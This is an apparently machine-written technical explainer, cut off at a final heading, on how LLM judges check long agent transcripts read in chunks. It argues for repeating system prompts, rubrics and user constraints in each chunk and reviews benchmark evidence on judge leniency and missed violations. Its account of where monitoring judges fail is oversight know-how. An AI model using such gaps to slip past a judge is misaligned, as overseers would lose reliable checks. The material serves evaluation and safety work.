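# Repeating system prompts, task instructions and constraints in every chunk of a transcript judged by a language model

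## How long transcripts are judged in chunks, and what each chunk leaves out

Developers and safety researchers often use one language model, called a judge, to check the work of another. The judge frequently reads a transcript, which is the full record of a conversation or an agent's run, including messages, tool calls and their results. Some transcripts are too long for a judge to read reliably in a single call, so evaluators split them into consecutive chunks and have the judge read each one separately.

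The rules an assistant has to follow usually appear near the start of the transcript, in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the user's first messages. A judge given only turns 51 to 60 is therefore shown what the assistant did in those turns but not the rules. The obvious fix is to repeat the rules in the judge's prompt for every chunk, though it is less clear how well this works.

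Some uses of a judge avoid this problem. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute to its open-source tool, describes scanners, which are functions that turn some part of a transcript into a readable result. One scanner checks for refusals, another for signs that the model knew it was being tested, and another for calls to tools that weren't available. An evaluator can often answer questions like these from a few lines of the transcript. It is harder to judge whether the assistant followed its instructions, because an instruction may appear a hundred thousand tokens before the action it governs (a token is a short piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word).

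### What a judge receives and returns

A compact formal description comes from Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. The judge J takes an instruction I and some content C, and returns a response R:

R = J(I, C), where I = {q, m} ∪ A and R = (e, z).

Here q is the task originally given to the system under evaluation, and m is the form of the judgment, which can be a score for one item, a preference between two, or a ranking of several. A is anything else the evaluator supplies, such as reference answers, formatting requirements or a rubric (the written criteria the judge scores by). In the response, e is an optional explanation and z is the judgment itself. The natural form for a chunk of a transcript is the simplest one, in which the judge receives one item and returns one verdict.

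This scheme doesn't prevent an evaluator from leaving things out of I. A judge will still score a chunk that has no task description or rules attached, and the score will look like any other.

Chen and colleagues described the scheme for LongJudgeBench, which tests judges on 1,944 items from six datasets against expert judgments. The benchmark uses long documents (research reports, scientific surveys, fiction and worked reasoning) rather than transcripts, so it bears on chunked judging only indirectly, but it gives a fair idea of how well judges handle long texts. Average accuracy across 32 combinations of model and prompt was 0.564, where guessing between two candidates would give 0.5. The best combination reached 0.674.

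### Why evaluators split long transcripts

The first reason for splitting a transcript is the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in long agent runs, lists windows of 32,768 tokens for the open model Qwen3 32B, 200,000 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 400,000 for GPT-5.2 and a little over a million for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents can fill even the large windows. The 50 failed runs in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) have a median log length of 286,000 tokens. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on finding the errors in 148 agent traces. The software-engineering traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, too long for three of the eight models. Those models date from early 2025, but the longest trace, at about 7.5 million tokens, would not fit in a million-token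 window either.

Text that the evaluator adds to the prompt, including repeated instructions, takes up space in the same window as the transcript. Some LongJudgeBench prompts overflowed the window, especially where they combined long outputs with reference texts and rubrics. Chen and colleagues scored each overflow as a wrong judgment because the judge had returned nothing valid. The failures clustered in a few combinations of model, prompt and dataset, so this is not a general weakness of judges. But they occurred even though the documents average only about 9,250 tokens, and those in the longest set under 29,000, which is short compared with agent logs.

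The evaluators in *TeleSWEBench* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks in telecommunications, also ran into the limit when they first gave the judge all the code changes and questions together. Either the input was too much for their computers or the models returned output that no program could parse. To save room, they later tried a version that worked from the meaning of the code across files instead of the code itself, but the verdicts became inaccurate.

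The second reason for splitting is accuracy, but the evidence for it is more mixed. In TRAIL, scores on every measure tended to be lower for longer traces, with modest correlations of −0.29 to −0.38. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) sorted the logs of failed multi-agent runs into five levels of length and asked a judge to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Accuracy fell with length for all three ways of reading the log, and was close to zero at the longest level. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked a judge to find the step where the fatal error began in each of 1,140 long failed runs. When the judge read the whole log at once, it named the exact step in 7.6% of cases. All six methods in the study did worse on every longer group of logs than on the shortest.

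LongRCA does not conclude that length itself causes the worse results, because its longer groups also contain different tasks and workflows. The task is hard for people too, and pairs of human annotators picked the same step only 40% of the time. In LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues sorted each of six datasets into quarters by length. Accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets, peaked in the second quarter on a fourth, and showed no clear downward trend on the other two.

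Whether to split a transcript seems to depend largely on the judge. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared how well judges chose between two responses to a long context. Kev-4B, a small decision model, scored 78.0% at 4,000 tokens and 44.4% at 64,000, though the second figure rests on nine items. GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% throughout. Two other models with 32,000-token windows scored zero at 64,000 tokens because the input didn't fit, and got 70% and 74% of the items they could answer. These results give no accuracy reason to split a transcript of moderate length for a strong judge. The case for splitting is better with small, cheap judges and very long transcripts.

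Reading a log in parts does not help by itself. In LongRCA, scanning the log step by step found the exact error in 5.3% of cases, and repeatedly halving the log found it in 3.4%. Both did worse than reading the whole log once. The best method, at 24.1%, summarised segments of the log, went back to the original text of the suspicious steps, and compared those steps with earlier instructions where the log had recorded any.

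Chunking guarantees that the judge sees every turn. The alternative for huge logs is to give the judge search tools and let it decide what to open. Raj and colleagues did this on the TRAIL traces, whose median length they put at 100,000 tokens. They found that Claude Opus 4.8 had read about 20,000 tokens of evidence after its first pass and 24,000 after three more rounds of prompting to look further. The extra reading improved its diagnoses. Reading only part of a log may be sensible when looking for the cause of a known failure, but it is a worry when checking compliance, since a breach can be anywhere and may leave no visible failure to search back from.

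The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, found that cutting agent runs at fixed lengths separated actions from their results and distorted the scores. Their rule sets a minimum and a maximum chunk length. Past the minimum, it cuts at the first safe point, such as after a tool returns its result or when the user gives a new instruction, and never while a call is still waiting for its result. If no safe point comes before the maximum, it cuts at the maximum. Cutting at safe points keeps an action with its immediate result, but it can't keep an action with a rule from forty turns earlier, since no chunk of reasonable size would hold both.

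### The rules that go missing

One annotated error in TRAIL shows what a chunk can leave out. A coding agent fetched a repository's description and printed all of it. Taken alone, that step is an ordinary print command, but it counts as an error because the agent's system instructions had limited printing to 500 characters. A judge given just that chunk could find the error only by guessing. The annotators classed it as a context handling failure, a category in which nearly all the models that Deshpande and colleagues tested scored zero, even though they were given the trace.

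A travel plan in LongRCA contains a similar error. The lodging agent recorded nightly prices as if they covered a two-night stay. Later steps checked the budget and corrected a separate mistake about food and activities, but didn't change the lodging total. Someone reading only those later steps would see an agent carefully correcting its budget. To see the lodging error, they would also need the pricing rule and the original record.

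Users also add rules during a conversation. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared an automated judge with exhaustive human review of an ordering assistant for a coffee brand. In one conversation, the customer mentions a dairy allergy partway through and asks the assistant to confirm the order anyway. A judge has to check the allergy against the items already in the cart to decide whether confirming was safe. Across the study, the judge caught fewer problems when it needed more of the conversation to identify them. It did moderately well on invented statistics, which appear in a single turn, but caught almost no problems that depended on the whole session.

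That finding is weaker support for repeating instructions than it looks. The conversations had five to nine user turns, so nobody had to split them into chunks. The main fault was in the rubric, which had three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation) and no place for safety or the state of the cart. The judge often detected defects in the cart or the confirmation step, but it filed 113 of its 114 notes about them under brand voice. None of these notes could block a release, because the developers had never connected the scores to the release check. An evaluator who repeats a constraint in every chunk should therefore make sure that the rubric has a place to record violations of it.

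The evaluator can supply the missing rules by repeating a pinned block of text in the judge's prompt for every chunk. The block typically contains the system prompt, the task, the rubric and any constraints, which are requirements that the system prompt or the user sets on the assistant's behaviour. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a scorer's input is limited to 8,192 tokens and always opens with the task description. If the input is too long, the oldest steps are removed first, but the task description and the step being evaluated always stay. *KLong* (2026) uses the word "pinning" for a related technique in training agents, where each piece of a long run keeps the early segment in which the agent reads a paper. Neither paper measures whether repeating instructions makes a judge enforce them better.

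### A travel assistant in six chunks

Suppose a travel assistant has a conversation of 60 turns and 120,000 tokens, where a turn is one user message and everything the assistant does in reply. The evaluator cuts it into six non-overlapping chunks of ten turns, each about 20,000 tokens long. The pinned block has 5,000 tokens: 3,500 for the system prompt, 300 for the user's first request and 1,200 for the rubric. A chunk and the block together have about 25,000 tokens, which would fit in a judge's 32,768-token window and leave about 7,700 for its answer.

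| Turn | Chunk | What happens | Standing at that turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | User caps hotels at $200 a night | Cap of $200 begins |
| 8 | 1 | Assistant books a steakhouse | Permitted |
| 25 | 3 | User asks for vegetarian restaurants only | Restaurant rule begins |
| 33 | 4 | Assistant books another steakhouse | Breach |
| 37 | 4 | Assistant books a $240 hotel | Breach |
| 42 | 5 | User raises the cap to $260 | Cap of $260 replaces $200 |
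| 55 | 6 | Assistant books another $240 hotel | Permitted |

Each booking is judged against the constraints in force at that turn, meaning those that the system prompt or the user has stated and nobody has withdrawn or replaced. The user had not yet said anything about restaurants when the first steakhouse was booked at turn 8, but the second was booked at turn 33, eight turns after they had. The two hotels cost the same, but the first, booked at turn 37, exceeded the $200 cap, while the second was within the $260 cap that replaced it. Two of the four bookings were therefore breaches, the second steakhouse and the first hotel, and both fall in chunk 4, which contains no constraint from the user.

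A judge could miss a violation by passing the steakhouse at turn 33. It could also raise a false alarm by marking the hotel at turn 55 as a breach, since the user had allowed the price by then.

Shortening the transcript instead of splitting it would be worse. When a run is too long for the model, AMA-Bench keeps the beginning and end and discards the middle. With a 32,768-token window and 4,000 tokens reserved for the answer, that leaves roughly turns 1 to 7 and 54 to 60. The judge would see the $200 cap and the $240 hotel at turn 55, but not the breaches or the change of cap in between.

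Even with the pinned block in place, the judge may not use the repeated text, and whether it does may depend on where the text appears in the prompt. Supplying criteria doesn't always improve judgments. In LongJudgeBench, a rubric raised average accuracy on one set of research reports from 0.55 to 0.71, but lowered it on medical reviews and on the content of scientific surveys. Repeating the block also costs more, because the same 5,000 tokens now go to the judge six times. It is also unclear which version of the constraints to repeat. A block copied from the opening of this conversation still lists the $200 cap in chunk 6, after the user has raised it, and doesn't mention vegetarian food.

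## What chunk judges are given besides their chunk

A pinned block can include the system prompt, the user's request, the rubric, any added constraints and a note of where the chunk falls in the transcript. Hardly any published judge gets all five. Most of the designs below weren't made for chunks, but their developers all had to choose what to show a judge besides the record of what the agent did. Their choices differed largely because they wanted the judge to answer different questions.

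### The system prompt

Without the system prompt, a judge can tell whether an action was sensible but not whether the operator allowed it. Suppose the travel assistant's system prompt requires it to read the total price back to the user before paying. If the assistant instead pays as soon as the user picks a hotel, a judge that sees only chunk 4 will think it was being efficient. Conversely, if the operator has forbidden advice about visas, the judge may mark the assistant down as unhelpful for correctly declining a visa question.

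By default, Inspect Scout, the scanning tool mentioned in the first section, removes the system messages, and nothing else, from a transcript before giving it to the model. The template in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, part of the tool's documentation, introduces the model as an expert in transcript analysis, then gives the transcript, the evaluator's question and the required form of the answer. Removing the system messages is harmless for a question such as whether the assistant refused a request. But if an evaluator asks "Did the assistant follow its system prompt?", the model has to answer without seeing that prompt, even if the transcript is only two messages long.

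According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, Scout splits any transcript that exceeds the scanning model's context window into segments that fit within 80% of the window, and scans each one independently with the same prompt. Every segment therefore comes with the question, but no transcript content is repeated across segments. Meridian Labs (2026) added this in version 0.4.20 in March, and the settings described here are those of version 0.4.31, from May. An evaluator can keep the system messages by setting `exclude_system` to false, which is enough if the transcript fits in one segment. In a longer transcript, the system message is the first message in the list, so it would land in the first segment and the judges of the other segments wouldn't see it.

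Putting the system prompt into the question is safer. Scout accepts a function in place of a fixed question. The function receives the transcript and returns the question as text, so it can put the system message before "Did the assistant break any of these instructions?" Every segment gets the same question, and therefore the system prompt too. An evaluator who already has the prompt in a file can pass it to a custom template as an extra variable. Evaluators can also use Scout's lower-level functions to loop over the segments and build a separate prompt for each. This is more work, but it allows the repeated text to differ between segments, which matters once the user starts changing the rules.

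The evaluator also has to leave room for the repeated text. For a judge with a 32,768-token window, 80% is about 26,200 tokens, so Scout would cut the 120,000-token travel conversation into about five segments instead of six. A full segment leaves about 6,550 tokens, and the 5,000-token pinned block would reduce that to about 1,550 for the template and the answer, which is tight for a judge that reasons at length. Scout lets the evaluator override the window size it detects, and entering 25,000 would bring the segments back down to 20,000 tokens.

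*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge each step taken by customer-service and data-science agents. For each step, the judge received everything the agent had, including the system prompt, the whole conversation so far and the list of available tools, along with the agent's output at that step. The judge's prompt included a reminder to be aware of the restrictions in the system prompt. Pisupati and colleagues withheld everything that came later, and the verdicts on earlier steps, because they wanted judgments that would also be possible while the agent was still running.

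This seems the right standard for what a chunk judge should know. An agent can only follow instructions it has already received. If the judge of chunk 1 has read the request for vegetarian restaurants at turn 25, it may wrongly fault the steakhouse booking at turn 8. But Counsel's way of meeting this standard doesn't work for transcripts that are too long to read at once, since the judge of the last step has to read nearly everything.

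Even with the full history, the judges raised many false alarms. Human annotators reviewed 1,131 of the judges' critiques and found that in 287 of them, about a quarter, the judge shouldn't have flagged anything. This false alarm rate was 41% for GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, 16% for the same model at high effort, and 13% for Qwen3-235B. All of them had the agent's system prompt, so the differences must come from how well they used the information they were given. The annotators only looked at steps that a judge had flagged, so the study doesn't measure how many violations the judges missed.

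### The user's request

A judge that isn't given the user's request can't check whether the assistant did what the user wanted. For example, a correctly made hotel booking in Porto is useless to a user who is going to Lisbon.

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge the user's task as context for grading a single rubric item. The paper tests agents on 200 long web tasks, such as using several websites to plan a trip. The instructions for a task average 272 words, and each task has about six rubric items. The judge considers one item per call. It receives the task (marked "context only"), the item, a note on how to verify it, the agent's full action history and every screenshot. Its instructions are to judge that item and "ignore all other implicit requirements".

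The label makes sense in that setting. One task asks for a summary of weather risks, with separate items for the lowest temperature forecast in Syracuse and the snowfall predicted by another weather office. The judge of the Syracuse item may need the task as context for what the user wanted, but it shouldn't fail the agent for omitting the snowfall, because another call judges that item.

*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same prompt for 184 personal-assistant tasks on a simulated desktop, and added a rule that an item fails if the agent met it but later undid the result. The judge has to see later steps to apply this rule. In both benchmarks, it reads the whole run. A chunk judge that sees the travel assistant book a hotel in chunk 2 can't tell whether the assistant cancelled the booking in chunk 3.

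The agents in MyPCBench also have a long system prompt, which tells them, among other things, where to put the final answer and when they may declare a task impossible. The judge's prompt includes none of this, so an agent that breaks one of these rules loses marks only if a rubric item covers it. This is reasonable for a benchmark of task completion, but it makes the prompt a poor template for checking compliance. Jang and colleagues also describe a summary of the simulated user as background for the judge, but their published prompt has no slot for it. Some tasks depend on such background, for instance when the user asks what they usually tip on food deliveries. The rubric can make up for the missing summary because its writers have already worked out which answer the user's records support.

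An evaluator who wants constraints enforced should be careful about labelling text "context only". If that label covered the travel user's opening request, and the rubric had no item on prices, a judge would be right to ignore the $200 cap. It would help to divide the pinned block into two labelled parts, one that the judge must enforce and one that only explains the situation. The system prompt may need dividing too, since it can contain both rules for the assistant and descriptions of its tools.

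### The whole rubric or one item at a time

Without a rubric, each judge applies its own standards, which may differ from chunk to chunk. An evaluator can repeat the whole rubric with every chunk or ask about one rubric item per call.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) uses a judge that answers four questions about a run in one call, including whether the agent got caught in loops, how well it did the task (on a four-point scale), and whether it succeeded. Any evaluation hints go at the end of the task goal, so the judge receives the user's request and the evaluation criteria as one text, with nothing to separate them.

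The best evidence for asking about one item at a time comes from Odysseys. Jang and colleagues compared two judges with human labels on 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. One judged each item separately and passed a run if it satisfied every item. The other, from the earlier benchmark Online-Mind2Web, gave a single pass or fail for the whole run. The item-by-item judge was 92.6% accurate, against 75.2% for the other. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.849, against 0.508.

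It isn't clear how much of this large gap comes from separating the items. The item-by-item judge was given criteria that the researchers had checked, with notes on how to verify them, while the other judge had to work out the requirements from the task description. The human annotators also rated the runs on the same rubric items, which probably favoured the judge that used them. A fairer test would give both judges the same rubric, one all at once and the other item by item.

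Asking about one item at a time also multiplies the number of calls. If the travel assistant's rubric had eight items, the six chunks would need 48 calls instead of six. Repeating the whole rubric with each chunk and requiring a separate verdict on each item would keep the total at six, but the judge's assessment of one item might then affect its assessment of another.

Items can also change meaning when the judge sees only a chunk. "The assistant sends a complete itinerary" might be satisfied in chunk 6 and look unmet in the other five, whereas a judge can check "no hotel costs more than the cap" in any chunk that contains a booking. The judges in Odysseys and MyPCBench can only answer "success" or "failure", which works because they read the whole run. A chunk judge needs a third answer for when its chunk has no evidence about an item. Otherwise it has to report a failure for work that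 the assistant did earlier or hasn't reached yet.

### Constraints, word for word or extracted

A judge of chunk 4 can't fault the second steakhouse unless someone has found the vegetarian rule in chunk 3 and added it to the block. The evaluator can copy the user's message verbatim or extract the requirement from it.

The Online-Mind2Web judge does both, in a way. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) gives it the name WebJudge and describes three steps:

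1. A model reads the task description and lists the key points that the agent must satisfy.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5.
3. The model gives a verdict based on the task description, the key points, the most relevant screenshots and the agent's actions.

*FocusMem* (2026) reproduces the extraction prompt, which limits key points to those "directly stated in the task description". One of its examples is "Filter by highest". Only screenshots that score at least 3 go on to the final step, up to fifty, and the judge doesn't read the agent's final answer.

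The final step gets both the list of key points and the original task, which is useful for chunked judging. The judge can check specific points and refer to the original wording if the list is wrong. Extracting the list once, before judging starts, also gives every chunk judge the same requirements.

Quoting the user verbatim avoids misstating the request, but each judge then has to interpret it, and six judges might read "nothing too expensive" in six ways. Extracting a list of requirements means interpreting the request only once, but any mistake is repeated in every chunk. If the user had said "under $200 a night unless breakfast is included" and the list kept only the number, every judge would wrongly flag a $220 hotel with breakfast. A person can check a short list before the judging starts. In Odysseys, one of the researchers verified each of the 1,225 rubric items, while WebJudge passes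 the model's key points directly to the later steps.

A pinned block should probably contain each extracted constraint next to the user's own words. Most of these quotations are a sentence or two, so they take little room. A 3,500-token system prompt is harder to fit, because quoting it in full and adding a list of constraints makes the block longer. An evaluator who is short of room could pin the list and only the passages of the system prompt that contain rules.

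WebJudge extracts requirements only from the task description. This is enough for its benchmark, where the user gives only one instruction. In a conversation like the travel assistant's, the evaluator has to extract constraints from every user message.

STITCH, the chunking method in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, passes a running summary from chunk to chunk instead of repeating any text. For chunk k, the judge computes

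(S_k, m_k) = f(B_k, m_{k−1}), with m_0 empty.

B_k is the text of the chunk, and m_{k−1} is the summary the judge wrote after the previous chunk. The judge returns a new summary, m_k, and a list, S_k, of the sub-tasks in the chunk, each scored from 1 to 10. After the last chunk, a final step uses only the scored sub-task descriptions to assess the whole run, including whether the agent completed its task.

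The task isn't a separate input to either step. The judge of the first chunk sees it because that chunk contains the start of the run, but later judges receive it only if the summaries preserve it. The judges' fixed instructions might repeat the task, but the definition doesn't require this, and the paper doesn't print the prompts. The experiments don't settle whether the summaries are good enough, because they measure how well models perform after training on the selected data, not whether the judge's scores were right.

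Even a good summary can lose a rule if enough judges rewrite it. Suppose each judge independently keeps any given constraint with a probability of 0.9. The $200 cap from chunk 1 passes through three summaries before it reaches the judge of chunk 4, so it gets there with probability 0.9³, about 73%. It would reach chunk 6 with probability 0.9⁵, about 59%, if the user hadn't replaced it. The 0.9 is made up, and real judges might do better with something as prominent as a budget. A pinned block avoids this problem because every judge gets the same copy.

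One advantage of a running summary is that it can pick up changes. The judge of chunk 5 reads the message that raises the cap to $260 and can pass the new figure on to the judge of chunk 6. A summary can also hold facts that aren't rules, such as which hotels the assistant has already booked. These are good reasons to use a summary as well as a pinned block, but not to rely on it for the constraints. Letting one judge brief the next also carries some risk, because an early misreading can affect every later verdict. Counsel avoided this by judging each step independently.

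### The chunk's place in the transcript

A judge that doesn't know where its chunk falls in the transcript can't tell whether something is missing or is in another chunk. If the user asks for an itinerary at turn 38 and the assistant promises to send one once the flights are booked, a judge of turns 31 to 40 may think the assistant never sent it. With the label "turns 31 to 40 of 60", the judge would know that the conversation continues. Counsel's judges can't see later steps either, and Pisupati and colleagues instructed them to assume that the agent will do what it says it will do next, unless the run is ending. A similar instruction would suit the judge of any chunk except the last.

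Position also matters for constraints that begin partway through the transcript. If the vegetarian rule applies from turn 25, the judge can apply it correctly only if its input shows which turns the chunk contains.

Scout supplies some of this information by default. It numbers the messages, and Meridian Labs designed the numbering to continue from one segment to the next. The numbers mainly serve to link the judge's citations to the original messages, but a judge whose segment opens with message 41 can also infer that it is not reading the beginning, though not how much follows. An evaluator who builds a prompt for each segment can add this, since Scout provides the segment's index. The prompts in Odysseys and MyPCBench give both the number of screenshots attached and the total number of steps in the run. In MyPCBench the judge receives at most the latest 200 screenshots, so in a longer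 run it could tell from the two numbers that some are missing.

A position note takes only a few tokens, so there is little reason to leave it out, though none of these projects tested whether judges use it.

### Several agents, several system prompts

In many runs, a main agent hands parts of the work to sub-agents, each with its own system prompt, so "pin the system prompt" is ambiguous. The natural choice is to pin the prompt of the agent whose actions are in the chunk, along with the main agent's instructions to it, which serve as its task. Faulting a sub-agent for breaking rules that only the main agent received would be unfair in the same way as faulting the steakhouse booking at turn 8.

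This requires chunks that don't mix agents. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* explains how Scout can arrange the events of a run into a tree and scan the main agent and each sub-agent separately, with a result for each. An evaluator who uses this feature should check which system prompt is included in the question. A function that copies the first system message of the whole run would probably give every sub-agent's judge the main agent's rules. A custom scanner can instead copy the system message from each agent's own messages.

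By default, this kind of scan leaves out helpers that act for only one turn under a different system prompt, such as one that checks shell commands before they run. This saves effort on mechanical steps, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the command checker obeyed its own instructions would have to include it explicitly. If an agent's context was compressed partway through a run, Scout normally reconstructs the full conversation, but an evaluator can choose to scan only the part after the last compression. The user's original wording may then survive only in the agent's own summary, or not at all, and the evaluator would have to take the constraints from the full record.

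Pinning only each agent's own prompt can miss user constraints that are lost when one agent delegates to another. Suppose the travel assistant hands restaurant bookings to a sub-agent but forgets to mention that the user asked for vegetarian restaurants. If the sub-agent books a steakhouse, it hasn't broken any instruction it received, so a judge given only the sub-agent's prompt would correctly pass it. To catch the error, the evaluator has to pin the user's constraints for every agent and ask separately whether the agent followed its own instructions and whether the result respected the user's. If the agent followed its instructions but the result broke the user's, the fault is probably in what the main agent passed on, which can be checked in the chunk where it delegated the work.

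## Evidence that repeated instructions and rubrics change verdicts

No published experiment appears to have the same judge read the same chunks with and without a pinned block. The closest is an ablation (an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute) in *VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025). The benchmark tests agents on 400 simulated tasks in food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. Runs are typically 50 to 100 turns long and often exceed the judge's context window, so the judge reads them in overlapping chunks called windows. Its prompt for each window includes most of the material described in the previous section.

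### How VitaBench's judge works

Each window has 10 turns and shares two with the next, so the judge advances eight turns at a time. A run of N turns (where N is more than 10) needs (N − 10)/8 + 1 windows, rounded up. For each task, the team wrote by hand a rubric of single requirements such as "restaurant within 500m".

The prompt for a window contains the environment information, the complete instruction given to the simulated user, the window's number and the total number of windows, the turns themselves, and every rubric item with its current status. All items start as false. The judge changes an item to true if the assistant achieves it in that window, and the updated list goes into the next prompt. In symbols,

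s_i = J(E, U, R, i, W_i, s_{i−1}), with s_0 = (0, …, 0),

where E is the environment information, U the user's instruction, R the rubric, W_i the text of window i and s_i the list of statuses after it. The run passes only if every status is 1 at the end.

STITCH, the chunking method with a running summary, also passes information from one judge to the next. But in VitaBench, as far as its printed prompt shows, only the statuses and the judge's reasons for them change between windows. The requirements stay the same, so they can't be lost.

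The paper's main text and its prompt differ on what happens when the assistant undoes something. In the main text, a satisfied item stays satisfied permanently, but the prompt lets the judge change it back to false if the assistant overturns an earlier correct result in the current window. The prompt's rule seems better and resembles the one in MyPCBench.

### One update step

The paper includes a run in which a user preparing for a family cruise from the Chinese port of Dalian asks for an accessible restaurant near the port, a table there for six at noon, a walking cane and adult diapers delivered to the restaurant around noon, and a first-class train ticket for his aunt. The run has 66 numbered entries, counting messages, tool calls and tool results. If each entry is a turn, the run fills exactly eight windows. The paper doesn't include the rubric for this task, so this example assumes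 four items, one for each request.

In window 1 (entries 1 to 10), the assistant recommends a restaurant 1.57 km from the port with accessible facilities, and the judge sets the first item to true. Window 2 (entries 9 to 18) starts by repeating the recommendation and the user's request for a table. The assistant then books the table and pays for it, so the judge sets the second item to true and gives its reason. The user brings up the cane and diapers in entry 18, but the item about them stays false because the assistant hasn't acted on it yet.

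Window 4 ends after the assistant sends the delivery order but before the result comes back. The prompt includes a warning that an assistant may believe it has placed an order when it hasn't, so a careful judge would leave the third item false. Window 5 repeats the order and adds the confirmation, with delivery due at 12:02. Neither window contains the user's request for delivery around noon, so the judge of window 5 can tell that 12:02 is a good time only because the prompt repeats the full instruction.

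The full instruction also includes requirements that the user hasn't yet told the assistant about. This does little harm if the judge only checks whether each goal was eventually met, but it could make verdicts on individual turns unfair.

### What happened without the rubric

The team tested four versions of the judge, all using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each version judged the model GLM-4.5's runs on tasks that combine several services, and the team compared the verdicts with human labels.

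| What the judge had | Runs passed | Agreement on runs | Agreement on rubric items | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows and rubric | 20% | 95% | 88.5% | 0.828 |
| Full run and rubric | 19% | 90% | 87.6% | 0.604 |
| Windows, no rubric | 91% | 22% | – | 0.018 |
| Full run, no rubric | 82% | 32% | – | 0.067 |

The formula for Cohen's kappa, which Odysseys also used, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

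Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave out passes at random at their usual rate. The figures for the version with windows and rubric fit a human pass rate of about 15%. Chance agreement is then 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.71, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or 0.828. A judge that failed every run would agree with the humans 85% of the time, but its kappa would be zero. (The figures for the full run with the rubric don't quite fit. The same human pass rate would give a kappa of about 0.65.)

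The rubric made a much bigger difference than reading in windows. Without the rubric, the judge passed 91% of the runs when reading in windows, while the humans passed about 15%, so it must have wrongly passed at least three-quarters of the runs. With the rubric, reading in windows improved agreement by five percentage points for verdicts on whole runs and by less than one point for individual items. The team attributes the weaker result from reading full runs at once to the judge's limited ability with long contexts, which is plausible, but the gap is small.

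The figure for individual items is probably the better guide to how well a judge would enforce constraints. A run fails if any item fails, so a mistake about one item often doesn't change the overall verdict. An evaluator who wants to know which rule the assistant broke needs the verdict on each item to be right, and even the best version got more than one in nine of them wrong.

It's hard to say how much of the rubric's benefit came from repeating it. Removing the rubric also removed the record of progress and the requirement that every item be satisfied. A judge asked for an overall impression may well be more lenient than one that has to confirm each requirement separately. The version with windows but no rubric also differed in having an external memory module to keep track of context. The human annotators must also have labelled the rubric items, which would favour a judge that used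 them, as in Odysseys.

No version removed only the user's instruction. The paper doesn't print the prompts for the versions without a rubric, so it isn't clear whether those judges still had the instruction. If they did, repeating the user's request in every window was far from enough, which would suggest that a pinned block containing only the request is also inadequate.

No version provided the rubric in the first window alone either, which would have separated the effect of having the criteria from the effect of repeating them. The distinction matters for a design like STITCH, where the first judge might pass the requirements on in its notes. It matters less if the judges work independently, because each judge then has the rubric only if its own call includes it.

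Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also an early 2025 model, and a current judge might be less generous without a rubric.

### Copying a rule or asking about it

A judge can miss a rule even when it has the whole conversation. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 273 conversations of at most ten turns, averaging about 1,200 words. In one, a user planning a children's film festival says at the start never to recommend films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. The user's last message asks for historical films and doesn't mention ratings.

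The researchers first gave the judge the full conversation, the model's response to the last message, and general criteria for passing or failing that type of test. The judge agreed with human raters 37% of the time. They then had people write a specific yes-or-no question for each conversation, which the judge could answer from the final response alone. Agreement rose to 94% overall, and from 44% to 92% in the 69 conversations that tested whether a model keeps following an instruction from the first turn.

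Agreement of 37% is very poor for a pass-or-fail question. The human raters passed only about 23% of the responses, so a judge that failed everything would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. The judge disagreed with the raters on 63% of the responses. At most about 23 of those percentage points could be responses it wrongly failed, so it must have wrongly passed at least about 40% of all the responses. VitaBench's judge was similarly lenient without a rubric.

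A judge of a single chunk doesn't need to see the early turns if the evaluator asks the right question. The judge of chunk 4 of the travel conversation could answer "Is every hotel booked in this chunk $200 a night or less?" without having read turn 1. However, the judges who did badly already had the user's instruction in their prompt. Copying a long system prompt into every chunk might leave a judge in much the same position, with the relevant rule somewhere in the prompt but nothing pointing to it.

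The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues selected conversations in two ways that widened it. They kept only conversations that at least three of six leading models had failed, and the judges, GPT-4o and Claude, came from the same families as two of those models. They also excluded any conversation whose yes-or-no question was too hard for models at the time to judge. The judges date from 2024, and the question writers knew which mistake each conversation was designed to cause, which an evaluator reading a real transcript usually won't know.

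The questions also need careful wording. "Yes" was supposed to mean that the response passed, but one printed example, about a guest with a nut allergy, asks whether any of the suggested desserts contain nuts, so "yes" would mean that the response failed.

The judge's task also affects its verdicts. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compared judges that saw the same full record of an agent's run but were asked either to judge the outcome or to examine the process and name the step that failed. On 200 runs with faults that left the final reply unchanged, asking judges to examine the process raised the detection rate by 31 percentage points (95% interval 24 to 38). This wasn't a test of chunking, but it suggests that a pinned block should tell the judge to check the assistant's actions against the constraints. A judge asked only whether the chunk went well may overlook a breach that caused no visible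 trouble.

### A checklist at every step

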